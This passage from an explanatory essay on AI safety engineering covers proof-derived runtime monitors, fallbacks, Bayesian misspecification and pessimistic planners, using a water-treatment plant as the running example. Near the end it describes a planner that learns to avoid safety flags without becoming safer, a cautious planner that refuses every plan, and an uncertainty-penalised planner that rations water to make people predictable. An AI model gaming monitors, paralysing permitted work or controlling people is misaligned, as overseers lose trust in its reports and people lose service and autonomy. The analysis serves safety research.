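However, every failure in these tests was a robot running out of time, so stopping early saved only time. Suppose 10% of runs fail, the monitor catches them all, and a false alarm wastes five times as much time as an early stop saves. The monitor then breaks even if it raises false alarms in about 2.2% of successful runs. If each early stop also prevents damage 20 times as serious as the lost time, the break-even rate rises to about 47%. Far more false alarms are therefore acceptable from a monitor that prevents disasters than from one that only saves time, provided its alarms come early enough to prevent the damage.

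### Deriving a monitor from a proof

When a verifier has proved a plan safe in a world model, engineers can check whether the proof still applies, which is more exact than checking whether the readings look unusual. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive such a check from the verified model, which describes both what the controller may do and how the physical world responds. The check determines whether some run of the model could lead from the last set of readings to the current one.

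Their running example is a tank that must not overflow. The controller sets the flow *f* at least every ε seconds, and the tank holds at most *m* liters. If *x* is the old water level and *x*⁺ the level after *t* seconds, ModelPlex derives the conditions

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

x⁺ = x + ft

x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

A theorem prover derives the monitor's conditions from the claim that the model can get from one reading, *x*, to the next, *x*⁺. It simplifies this claim as far as possible before the readings are known. The monitor then evaluates the remaining arithmetic with measured values, which takes little computation. If every pair of consecutive readings passes, the proof guarantees that the system was safe at each reading.

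ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor. Suppose the tank holds 100 liters and contains 90, and the controller acts every 20 seconds:

- **The controller monitor** checks a command before it takes effect. The model allows a flow of at most (100 − 90)/20 = 0.5 liters per second, so the monitor blocks a command of 0.6 and substitutes a safe one.
- **The prediction monitor** also allows for errors in the model of the physical world. If the real flow can differ from the command by 0.1 liters per second, a command of 0.5 could bring the level to 102 liters. The monitor therefore blocks any command above 0.4.
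- **The model monitor** checks what happened. After 20 seconds at 0.4, the exact model predicts 98 liters. Real readings would rarely match that exactly, so the engineers build the same tolerance of 0.1 into the model, and the monitor accepts 96 to 100. A reading of 94 indicates a leak or a faulty valve, and the system switches to its fallback.

Mitsch and Platzer explain that watching for an overflow isn't enough, because the monitor would detect it only after the tank had overflowed. Their follow-up, *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), contrasts physical systems with software, where it may be enough to suspend a program when it violates a requirement. A bad command can be replaced before it reaches a valve or motor, but a departure from the physical model can be detected only through its effects.

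The fallback is guaranteed to keep the system safe only if the real world deviates from the model by no more than a known amount. If the inlet valve jams open and lets in 1 liter per second, the tank will overflow within 10 seconds, before the next reading. Mitsch and Platzer say that without a limit on the deviation, a fail-safe action is only a best effort to reduce the harm.

In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs to the program that runs on the machine and tested it on ordinary robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the physical environment matches the model, and verified monitors check this during operation.

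### What a passing check leaves out

ModelPlex compares the quantities that appear in the model. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the monitor remains correct even if quantities irrelevant to the model and its safety condition, such as the water's temperature, change arbitrarily. This is useful because otherwise a warm day could trigger the fallback. But it also means the monitor would pass plan C, the sludge discharge, because the river appears in neither the model nor the turbidity limit. The engineers can add a check that another quantity stays constant, but they have to think of that quantity and measure it.

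A monitor can sometimes detect a hidden cause through its effects on measured quantities, as a falling water level reveals a leak. If the plant drew its water from downstream of the discharge, the sludge might eventually disturb the turbidity readings, but the fish could be dead by then. The monitor also can't detect that a turbidity meter has always read too low, because the model's predictions match the meter's readings.

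Proofs and monitors also place conflicting demands on a world model. A cautious model allows for everything that might happen, which makes its guarantees more likely to hold in reality. But an observation contradicts a model only if the model rules it out or makes it very unlikely. If a hypothesis allows any number of fish deaths, the plant's daily fish counts can never contradict it. To detect surprises, engineers may therefore need a second, more precise model that predicts what will normally happen, alongside the broad one they use in the proof.

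### Operating limits and fallbacks in automated driving

Builders of automated vehicles define a confident region in advance, which they call the operational design domain. It is the set of conditions in which they designed the system to work, and it may specify types of road, a range of speeds, an area on a map, the weather and the time of day. If a system is restricted to motorways in dry weather, the car's position and a rain sensor can show when the car is about to leave the domain.

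The advantage over a learned uncertainty estimate is that people can read the limits, test the car within them and dispute them. But the list contains only conditions its writers thought important, so a dry motorway with a mattress in the road may satisfy every item. Engineers still need to check the car's behavior inside the domain. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes how ModelPlex can do this for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for keeping a safe distance from other vehicles.

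A car also needs a fallback when it reaches the edge of its domain. Under the engineering standard SAE J3016, a system with level 3 automation prompts a person to take over, while a level 4 system must reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, for example by stopping on the hard shoulder. Both fallbacks rely on their own assumptions, such as the driver being awake or the shoulder being clear.

The same is true of any backup policy. It takes over just after the main model has proved wrong, so its own model must still hold in those conditions. A controller that stops a car by braking needs little information about other drivers, but it needs an accurate estimate of tire grip. If ice triggered the alarm, the main controller and the backup may share a false assumption about grip. Engineers can reduce this danger by giving the backup a simpler task and wider safety margins, and by testing it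 in conditions that make the main controller fail.

### The Safeguarded AI programme's plans

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme planned to train backup policies. In the programme's first thesis, from 2024, David Dalrymple described a main policy that would perform well in typical situations and have safety guarantees for a particular domain over a limited period. If the system could not verify that this policy was safe, it would switch to a backup that performed less well but had stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. A fast verifier might run during operation, especially where checking every case in advance would take too much computation. The system would also compare sensor data with the assumptions about the environment used in its safety proof. Dalrymple considered this monitoring worthwhile even for a neural network that had already been fully verified.

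The programme dropped its machine-learning part before choosing a team for it. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon gain many of the required abilities without a dedicated project, and that he probably would not have selected any team.

The May 2026 thesis reports the move of £18 million into tools and keeps run-time monitoring as "defense-in-depth", an extra layer of protection behind the proofs. Ammann places monitoring among the tools for human oversight, where it would check whether observations fit the mathematical model and show people any anomalies that might affect safety. The programme still wants a modeling language that can express both Bayesian uncertainty and Knightian uncertainty, which is represented by a set of probabilities. One possible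 application is still a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller that are certified together. But the programme no longer has a separate project to train backup policies, so the teams building applications would have to do that work.

Both theses describe plans and report no tests of a monitor or backup. The programme is due to end in late 2027 and now prioritises applications in cybersecurity. Fallbacks are often easier to build for software because an operator can suspend a program or restore an earlier version, but neither step can make a leaked secret private again.

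## Whether uncertainty reveals effects the model leaves out

A designer who can't list every side effect of an AI system's plans can't rely on the system's uncertainty to reveal the rest. Uncertainty may flag a plan with strange consequences, but it can miss effects that the world model leaves out. At the water plant, the five models disagreed about plan B because its dose was untried, but the danger was cloudy water, which the models represent. Plan C sends sludge into a river that no model represents, and the models disagreed about it no more than about plan A.

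### Two rivers

Two versions of the plant could be identical except that in one the river dilutes the sludge harmlessly, and in the other the sludge kills the fish. Nothing that happens in the river affects any quantity the plant measures.

Let *D* be the plant's records and *r* any random numbers an estimator uses, such as the starting weights of an ensemble. Every estimate of uncertainty then has the form

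u(π) = g(D, π, r)

where *g* is some fixed procedure. The plan π is the same in both worlds, and so are the probabilities of every possible *D* and *r*. The estimate *u*(π) therefore has the same distribution in both. By Bayes' rule, a flag on the plan changes the odds that the fish will die by the factor

P(flag | fish die) / P(flag | fish live) = 1

so someone who gave this a probability of 2% before seeing the estimate should still give it 2% afterwards. A larger ensemble or more turbidity records would change *g* or *D* in the same way in both worlds, so neither would help.

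This argument is valid but narrow. It requires the two worlds to match in everything the estimator receives, so it fails if the estimator also gets a fish count or a biology textbook. It also compares one plan in two worlds, whereas a safeguard compares many plans in one world. Plans with a high *u* may have unmodeled effects more often than other plans, even though we can't tell from *u* whether plan C has one. In the same way, older patients are ill more often, although a given patient's age is the same whether or not they are ill.

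### Confidence in the closest wrong model

Dalrymple and colleagues note that many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in novel situations. They write that Bayesian induction, which infers a distribution over world models, can solve this problem in theory. That depends on the hypotheses including a true model or one close to it.

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that when every hypothesis in the model is wrong, the posterior still concentrates, under certain conditions, on a limited set of them. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) describes the usual case, in which the posterior shrinks to the one hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006), has a similar result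 for models with infinitely many parameters, so making a model more flexible does not by itself solve the problem.

Suppose a plan really breaches the turbidity limit on 30% of days, but the system has only two models, which put the rate at 20% and 50% and start with equal probabilities. After 100 days with 30 breaches, the odds favor the 20% model by 224 to 1. After 200 days with 60 breaches, they favor it by about 50,000 to 1. The system becomes almost certain of a rate that is ten percentage points too low.

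Counting the breaches would expose this error. The 20% model predicts 40 breaches in 200 days, with a standard deviation of about 6, so 60 breaches would be very surprising. The posterior doesn't reflect this mismatch because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other. Run-time checks can therefore catch a wrong model that has a high posterior probability.

A posterior can also be much too narrow even when it is centered on the right value. In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, the model assumes that observations have a variance of 1, but the real variance is σ². The model's 95% credible interval for the mean extends 1.96/√*n* on each side, but it should be σ times as wide. If σ = 10, the interval contains the true mean only about 16% of the time, however many observations there are. If σ is below 1, the interval is wider than necessary, so misspecification can also make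 a system too cautious.

Berk's paper includes an example in which the posterior never settles. This can happen when a system observes tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/4 or that it is 3/4. Each head triples the odds in favor of 3/4, and each tail divides them by three. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which makes the system virtually certain of one wrong hypothesis. After enough further tosses, it will be just as certain of the other.

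### When an omitted effect leaves a trace

The two-worlds argument doesn't apply if the omitted effect feeds back into something the plant measures, as it might if the plant drew its water from downstream. But a small effect takes time to detect. Suppose the sludge raises the turbidity of the treated water by 0.002 NTU. If hourly readings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 NTU, the average of *n* readings has a standard error of 0.02/√*n*. The effect reaches three standard errors after 900 readings, which take more than five weeks.

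A warning can come earlier if the action is unusual in a feature the system represents. Plan C opens a river valve that the operators have always kept closed. The world model leaves out the valve because its position doesn't affect turbidity, but a detector that receives the full list of commands could flag the plan without any information about fish. So it makes sense to give the detector more inputs than the world model has.

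However, a detector with more inputs detects more irrelevant novelty. If it reads 100 independent features, and each takes a new value in 1% of harmless plans, it will find something new in 63% of them. The warning can also disappear too early. Once the operators have opened the valve a few times and seen normal turbidity readings, an open valve is no longer new, even if nobody has checked the river.

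Disagreement between models at different levels of detail can also reveal an omitted effect. A coarse model of the plant might track only the weight of solid material that enters and leaves. Suppose the plant produces 4 tonnes of sludge a day. Under plan A, trucks take away 4 tonnes. Under plan C, they take away nothing and the pile at the plant doesn't grow, so the coarse model can't account for 4 tonnes a day. This shows that the plan has an effect outside both models, though it doesn't show what the sludge does to the river. The method works because mass is conserved. It doesn't work for noise, smells or the trust of people who live nearby, which aren't conserved.

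Burgess and Cohen, in *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose combining models that each cover only part of the world. A weather model, for example, would make predictions only about the weather. They report a proof that the combined predictions become accurate on the occasions when an accurate partial model is active, and were still working on similar results for bounding the probability of harm. Such a system could also treat having no active model as a warning, since it would have no basis for an answer. But this warning would protect the river only if something prompted the system to predict what happens to the fish.

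### Lava that the designer forgot

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a test in which uncertainty reveals a danger the designer overlooked. The designer writes a reward function for a robot that must reach a target on a map of dirt and grass. The robot must then cross new maps on which 5% of the squares are lava. Because the designer never considered lava, a robot that follows the reward function literally may drive through it.

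Their alternative treats the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted. A path ξ has reward *w*ᵀφ(ξ), where φ(ξ) describes the terrain along the path and *w* contains a weight for each feature. If the true weights are *w*\*, the probability that the designer writes w̃ for the training map M̃ is

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp( β E[ w\*ᵀφ(ξ) ] )

The average is over the paths the robot would take on the training map if it followed w̃, and β represents how good the designer is at writing reward functions.

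No path on the training map crosses lava, so the true weight for lava has no effect on this probability, and the robot remains as uncertain about that weight as it was at the start. It then samples weights from its posterior and plans for the worst of them. Suppose a path across two squares of lava takes 6 steps, a detour takes 10, and each step loses 1 point. A literal robot that gives lava a weight of 0 scores the paths at −6 and −10 and takes the short one. If the weight could be anything from −10 to 10, the short path's worst case is −26, so the cautious robot takes the detour.

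In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava. Instead, each type of terrain produced 50 sensor values drawn from its own distribution. When the designer fitted the reward function directly to these values, the cautious robot still avoided lava. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labeled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target, which removed the unfamiliar pattern before the planner could respond to it.

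Disagreement between sensors helped too. In another test, two sensors always agreed on the training map, but on the new maps one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The cautious robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed.

These results show that a system can avoid a danger nobody told it about, at least in a small grid world. But the robot's sensors could detect the lava, and the robot could correctly predict that a path would cross it. It lacked only information about how bad that would be. At the water plant, by contrast, the predicted result of plan C contains nothing unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that their method needs hypotheses that include a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For example, if the robot represented terrain only by its color values, a linear reward function probably could not separate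 lava from safe ground.

### A controller that seemed to settle

Control engineers encountered unflagged errors in adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings while running so that a machine follows a desired signal. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several such controllers were stable, assuming the designer knew certain facts about the machine's structure. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when that assumption is slightly wrong.

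The controller's model of a simulated machine included only one response to each command, which died away over about a second. The simulation itself had two more responses that died away about 15 times as fast, the kind of detail designers usually leave out. The controller had to hold the output at 2.0 despite an oscillating disturbance with an amplitude of 0.5. The output appeared to settle into a steady oscillation around the target, but one of the controller's settings kept drifting, and the system became unstable within about 560 seconds.

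The time to failure was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output, so halving that disturbance would make the controller last four times as long. A test of fixed length could therefore easily miss the failure. With a constant target, none of the controllers that Rohrs and colleagues analyzed could counter the drift, whatever the frequency of the disturbance.

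The drifting setting was a warning sign, but it wasn't visible in the output. In a commentary published with the paper, Karl Johan Åström explains that many combinations of settings fit a constant target equally well, so even a small disturbance can push the controller from one to another. He suggests monitoring whether the input is varied enough to determine the settings. If it isn't, the system can add small test signals or stop adapting. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, a later thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offers a solution for one class of linear systems whose full state the controller can access, but an open-ended environment doesn't meet those conditions.

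### Weather models that had never seen a major storm

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on global records from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they left out every sample in which sea-level air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, which removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones. For a control version, they removed the same number of samples at random but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

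For Hurricane Lee in 2023, Sun and colleagues combined the five networks with 51 slightly different starting conditions, which gave 255 forecasts per version. In almost all the forecasts from the control version, and from a version trained on all the data, the pressure fell below 970 hPa, the threshold for Category 5. In every forecast from the version trained without strong storms, the hurricane weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for five days. These forecasts agreed on a moderate storm, and Sun and colleagues found no signal that the forecasts were inaccurate.

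Ordinary tests wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because the version without strong storms was about as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and cyclone paths.

A novelty detector might have helped when a forecast started after the storm's pressure had already fallen below 988 hPa, because the input was then unlike the training data. When the forecast started a day earlier, there would have been little unusual to detect, since the input was an ordinary weaker storm and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. A detector that used only pressure would have failed in both cases, because the training data included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa.

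Checking the forecasts against physics might not have distinguished good forecasts from bad ones. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, wind and pressure in a cyclone approximately satisfy a known balance. Within about 200 kilometers of the storm's center, the forecasts violated this balance whether or not the training data included strong storms.

However, a novel case doesn't always lead to an error. Versions trained without strong storms from just one ocean region did much better in that region than the version trained without strong storms from anywhere. In the Western Pacific, the version missing only that region's strong storms did about as well as the fully trained one on 3 of 13 storms. An alarm that rejected forecasts for every storm stronger than any in the local records would have rejected these useful forecasts too.

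FourCastNet is an old model, and newer ones explicitly represent uncertainty. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three of the newer models on 178 cyclones. One of them, FGN, forecast storm location better than the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms scored from 2025. But FGN and another model, GenCast, still tended to underestimate the strongest winds, and their ensembles had calibration errors.

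One possible cause is that both models first trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that underestimates cyclone winds. Their predicted intensities stayed close to those in ERA5 even after further training on another dataset. Nobody removed strong cyclones from these models' training data, so the study doesn't repeat the test with missing storms.

The weather models had a variable for pressure, so forecasters could find the error within days. For the river, nobody is measuring the quantity the model gets wrong.

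### Suspecting whatever has no precedent

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent doesn't need to tell the two worlds apart, because it avoids any unprecedented event that leads to disaster under a plausible enough hypothesis. If the agent's records include the command that opens the river valve, "the valve opens" is such an event. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would keep the valve closed whether or not the sludge would kill fish.

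Cohen and Hutter also describe a simpler rule for a weak agent in a simple environment, where the agent takes only actions that the mentor has taken in exactly the same state. In a complex environment, the same state hardly ever occurs twice, so an agent under this rule could do almost nothing. If the environment changes over time, an action that was safe before may not be safe now.

Every action is new in some respect, if only because of the date, so the pessimistic agent uses its prior to decide which novelties matter. A short program can recognize "the valve opens", so the agent takes that event seriously, but an event with a very long description falls below its cutoff, even if it would be catastrophic.

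The event also has to appear in the agent's records. Suppose the plant pays a contractor to remove its sludge, and the contractor stops taking it to a landfill and starts dumping it in the river. If the agent gives the same order and receives the same receipt as before, it has no evidence that anything unprecedented has happened, and the two-worlds argument applies again.

### Doubting the whole set of models

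Economists distinguish ambiguity, which is doubt about which model in a set is correct, from concern about misspecification, which is doubt about whether the set contains a correct model at all. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted ideas from control engineering to represent misspecification. Their decision-maker starts with a reference model and considers distorted versions of it, giving less weight to those further from it.

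Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci combine both kinds of doubt in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020). One version of their rule gives a plan the value

V = min over p of { E_p[score] + κ min over q in Q of KL(p‖q) }

Here *Q* is the set of models, and *p* can be any distribution of outcomes, including one outside *Q*. If κ is very large, only distributions in or near *Q* matter, and the rule becomes ordinary maximin. A smaller κ means less trust in *Q* and lets worse distributions count.

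This protects well against a danger whose probability the models understate. Suppose the only model gives a plan a 99.9% chance of scoring 12 and a 0.1% chance of scoring −1,000. The expected score is about 11. With κ = 200, the plan's value falls to about −17, so the planner would instead choose a routine plan that is certain to score 10.

The rule does not change plan C's score. Suppose the models give plan A a score of 10 and plan C a score of 13, each with probability 1. No distribution at a finite KL divergence from *Q* can then give any other score positive probability, so plan A is worth 10 and plan C is worth 13 for every positive κ. The rule allows for errors in the models' probabilities, but it considers only outcomes to which the models already give positive probability.

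### Where the error rate comes from

Engineers have to supply the ε in Dalrymple and colleagues' bound (1 − ε)ⁿ, even though the bound appears to cover every kind of model error, including omitted effects.

The guaranteed chance of completing *n* steps without an error depends on how ε is defined. If ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that there has been none so far, the guarantee is (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is only the overall error rate at each step, errors at different steps might all fall in different runs, so the guarantee is only 1 − *n*ε. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the first guarantee is about 37% and the second is zero.

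Showing that ε is small enough takes a lot of testing. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.00001. If engineers test *N* independent steps and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*N*, so they would need to test around 300,000 steps without finding an error.

The tested conditions must also match the conditions of use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that completes a million test miles without a failure. If human drivers later become more aggressive around such vehicles, the measured failure rate may no longer apply.

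Even then, the tests cover only errors that somebody can observe, so 300,000 correct turbidity predictions would provide no evidence about the rate of harm to the river. To include omitted effects in ε, the engineers would need evidence from outside the model, such as surveys of the river or records of what went wrong at similar plants.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the broader objection that the world may be too complex to model well enough. They argue that an AI system can pose a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that sufficiently accurate world models should therefore be possible. This argument is reasonable for plans that depend on accurate prediction, but less convincing for side effects, because a system can kill fish without understanding them. They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that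 a world model makes those assumptions explicit. That helps with assumptions someone has written down, but the assumption that the river doesn't matter is easy to miss because it is made by leaving a variable out.

### What a flag is worth

Uncertainty can still be useful evidence if the safeguard flags plans with unmodeled effects more often than other plans. Suppose 2% of plans cause some unmodeled harm, and the safeguard flags 60% of those plans and 20% of the rest. These invented rates give the following results for 10,000 plans.

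| | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 1,960 | 2,080 | 5.8% |
| Not flagged | 80 | 7,840 | 7,920 | 1.0% |

Flagged plans are almost three times as likely to be harmful as plans overall, and unflagged plans are half as likely. The flag is useful, though reviewers would have to examine about 17 flagged plans for each harmful one they found.

The 60% figure may combine two different groups of harmful plans. Suppose half the harmful plans leave some trace in the system's data, and the safeguard flags all of those. The other half leave no trace, so the safeguard flags them at the same 20% rate as harmless plans. The overall rate is then 60%, and all 80 of the harmful plans it misses leave no trace. A better estimator using the same data couldn't catch more of them without also flagging more harmless plans.

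These percentages describe plans drawn at random, but a planner picks the plan with the best score. Plans that harm something the model omits may score unusually well, because causing that harm can save money, as it does in plan C. Suppose the scores of harmless plans are normally distributed with a mean of 10, and those of harmful plans with a mean of 13, both with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the chance that the best-scoring unflagged plan is harmful.

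| Unflagged plans compared | Chance that the best one is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 96% |

With only ten plans to compare, the best unflagged plan is already more than four times as likely to be harmful as a random plan chosen without the safeguard. Even if the safeguard caught 90% of harmful plans instead of 60%, the best of 1,000 unflagged plans would still be harmful about 63% of the time.

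The risk rises with the number of plans compared only because the harmful plans score higher. If they scored no better than the others, the risk would stay at 1%. Searching less hard also reduces the risk. A planner that picked at random among the unflagged plans with scores above 10 would choose a harmful one about 2% of the time, but its chosen plans would score only about 10.8 on average.

If engineers train the planner to avoid flags, it could learn to propose fewer plans that trigger them without proposing fewer harmful ones. The engineers might then conclude from the drop in flags that the plans had become safer. To check this, they would need to examine a random sample of unflagged plans and measure effects that the world model doesn't include.

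## Paralysis, unsafe defaults and incentives to control

A safeguard that catches only some unmodeled effects may not be worth installing, because caution has drawbacks. A cautious planner may refuse every plan or keep to a default that is itself harmful. It may also reduce its uncertainty by controlling people.

### When every plan looks equally bad

Long plans are the hardest to approve. If each step independently has a 1% chance of taking the world outside the confident region, a rule that allows at most a 5% chance of leaving it over the whole plan would reject every plan longer than five steps.

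Very wide sets of probability distributions cause problems even for short plans. Suppose the water plant can follow plan A (the routine dose) or plan B (the untried dose), or shut down for a day while the town uses its reservoir. The engineers' set contains every distribution formed by moving up to a fraction ε of the probability from the predicted score *s* to a disaster scored at −100. A plan's worst-case expected score is (1 − ε)*s* − 100ε. The engineers make ε larger for less familiar plans.

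| Set | ε for A, B and shutdown | Worst case for A | Worst case for B | Worst case for shutdown | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 14 | −5 | B |
| Narrow | 2%, 20%, 0.4% | 7.8 | −8.8 | −5.4 | A |
| Wide | 20%, 100%, 4% | −12 | −100 | −8.8 | Shutdown |
| Unlimited | 100%, 100%, 100% | −100 | −100 | −100 | No preference |

With the narrow set, the planner rejects the untried dose, as intended. With the wide set, it closes the plant, although the model predicts that plan A would score 15 points more. With the unlimited set, maximin no longer gives a reason to avoid plan B, so a planner that breaks ties at random may choose it.

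García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe an early experiment with extreme pessimism. In 2003, Gaskett tested an algorithm called Q̂-learning in a simulated world with a cliff and random events. The algorithm estimates the total future reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and updates the estimate by

Q̂(s, a) ← min{ Q̂(s, a), r + γ max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′) }

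An estimate can only decrease, so a single bad result lowers it permanently. If a step near the edge has a 1% chance of ending in a fall, an agent that takes it 300 times has a 95% chance of falling at least once. After the first fall, the agent values the step as if a fall were certain. Gaskett found that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

Gaskett also tried a compromise, in which the agent values the next state at

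(1 − β) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) + β min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

This amounts to assuming that the agent will take the worst available action with probability β at each later step. With β = 0.5, the agent was as pessimistic as with Q̂-learning, but it did sometimes reach the goal. The assumed risk compounds over a long path. If the worst action at each of ten steps is to walk off the cliff, an agent with β = 0.5 estimates its chance of reaching the goal at 0.1%, compared with 60% for β = 0.05.

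Gaskett's agents planned for the worst outcome that chance could produce, not for the worst of several plausible models. The experiment is therefore good evidence against planning for the worst conceivable outcome, but weak evidence against planning for the worst model in a moderate set.

Paralysis can also prolong itself, because a plant that never tries a higher dose collects no data to narrow its set of models for that dose. Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues, in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, credit pessimistic value estimates with much of the recent improvement in one family of learning algorithms, but note that pessimism directly reduces exploration.

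One defense of pessimism is that the errors it adds usually do less damage than the errors it removes. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes pessimism as accepting more underestimates in return for fewer overestimates. An overestimate draws the planner toward a bad plan, whereas underestimating one good plan does little harm if another is available. This supports moderate pessimism, but not pessimism so strong that it underestimates every plan.

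Cohen and Hutter argue informally that even a 99% pessimistic agent could outperform people. Roughly, such an agent can be expected to act on any pattern in which it has more than 99% confidence, and they suspect that people very often miss such patterns. Their argument is plausible at 99%, but their safety theorem typically requires a β much closer to 1, and far fewer patterns would meet that threshold.

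Designers can also shorten the plans. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie explain an early version of the Safeguarded AI plan by David "davidad" Dalrymple. A high-level policy would run for a limited time, such as a week, and the narrower agents under it for perhaps a minute. People could then revert to an earlier stage and start again. Fresh observations would keep prediction errors from accumulating over months, but each short plan would have to end in a state where a safe action was still available.

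### Doing nothing is also a plan

Forbidding uncertain plans protects people only if the remaining options include a safe one. Control engineers express this requirement with a control invariant set, a set of states in which the system always has an action that keeps it in the set. If the confident region contains such a set and every state in the set is acceptable, a system that starts in the set can remain in it. Otherwise, the system may eventually have to leave the confident region or accept a bad outcome within it.

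A medical system might have to decide whether to give a patient an untried drug for a serious infection. A rule against unfamiliar actions would reject the drug. But if doctors treated nearly all earlier patients within three days, the system has little data on patients who are still untreated on the fourth. By then, withholding treatment is also unfamiliar, and it may be fatal. A detector that checks only the drug would miss this, so the system has to evaluate "no treatment" as an action too.

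Conditions can also move outside the confident region without any action by the system. During a heat wave, the river that supplies the plant may be warmer than at any time in the plant's records. Predicting the effect of even the routine dose then requires extrapolation. A strict rule would shut down the plant when the town most needs water, and the shutdown would become harmful once the reservoir ran dry.

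A partial remedy is to charge a plan only for the uncertainty it adds to the default:

max(0, u(π) − u(default))

This would let the plant keep operating in the heat wave. But if the default is itself highly uncertain, the rule hardly penalizes anything. So designers still need evidence that the default is safe in unusual conditions, whether it is a shutdown, a backup policy or a request to a mentor.

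### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Without a default known to be safe, a system might try to find one by experiment. This can work in a recoverable environment, where, as García and Fernández explain, the best policy is still achievable after any finite sequence of wrong actions. Helicopter flight doesn't meet this condition, because a crashed helicopter can't recover by itself.

Where mistakes are permanent, no learning algorithm can guarantee safety by itself, as in the earlier choice between heaven and hell, and more options make the odds worse. Suppose a system must choose one of ten untested actions. One is safe, the other nine cause irreversible disaster, and the system's data are consistent with any of the ten being the safe one. The system's probabilities of picking each action add up to 1, so it picks at least one of them with a probability of 10% or less. If that action is the safe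 one, the system causes a disaster at least 90% of the time. Waiting helps only if it is safe and brings information about which action is the safe one.

Cohen and Hutter cite a related proof that an asymptotically optimal agent, one whose performance approaches the best possible in every environment it considers, cannot behave safely in general. Such an agent has to keep testing actions that might be better, and some of them may be traps.

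The missing information has to come from outside the agent's own experiments, for example from a mentor. Some methods instead allow only policies that can return to the starting state with a chosen probability, but estimating that probability requires an accurate model of the way back.

### Making people predictable

A planner that loses points for uncertainty can raise its score by learning more about the world or by making the world easier to predict. Suppose the plant's five models predict how demand on a holiday weekend will affect the water's turbidity, and their predictions under plan A span 0.4 NTU. With a penalty of 5 points per NTU, the plan's score falls from 10 to 8. Plan B supplies households only at fixed hours. It scores 9 before the penalty, but its predictions span only 0.04 NTU, so its final score is 8.8. The planner therefore chooses to ration water, although nobody asked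 it to control when people use it.

Dalrymple's plan tries to remove incentives of this kind. A system that maximizes its chance of success can nearly always raise it a little by gaining more power, so he proposes to cap the score at a reasonable probability, such as 98%. He also proposes that the score penalize divergence from the status quo, the course the world would take if no powerful AI system acted.

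Dalrymple recognizes that this penalty gives the system a new incentive to take control of irrelevant parts of the world to keep them on their expected course. His remedy is a world model with high Knightian uncertainty about human decisions, so that the most effective way to limit the largest possible divergence would be to leave people alone.

The argument works if the planner compares the outcome under each hypothesis about people with the status quo under that same hypothesis. In an invented example, the plant must repair a water main, and each household draws its water at either 7 or 9 o'clock. Divergence is the share of households that change their time because of the AI system. The table gives the expected divergence if the model has a probability for each household's usual time, and the worst-case divergence if it doesn't.

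| What the model assumes | Leave households alone | Supply water only at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% would choose 7; the roadworks change the time for 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Any share might choose 7; the roadworks change the time for at most 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Any share might choose 7; the roadworks may change the time for any share | 100% | 100% |

If the planner has a precise model of people, it can reduce the divergence by controlling them. In the second row, the planner doesn't know what people would have done, so it can't force them to do it. Leaving them alone becomes the better plan, as Dalrymple intended. But if the planner compares every outcome with a single forecast of the status quo, controlling people becomes the better plan again. Unpredictable people may depart from the forecast, and forcing them to follow it reduces the divergence to zero.

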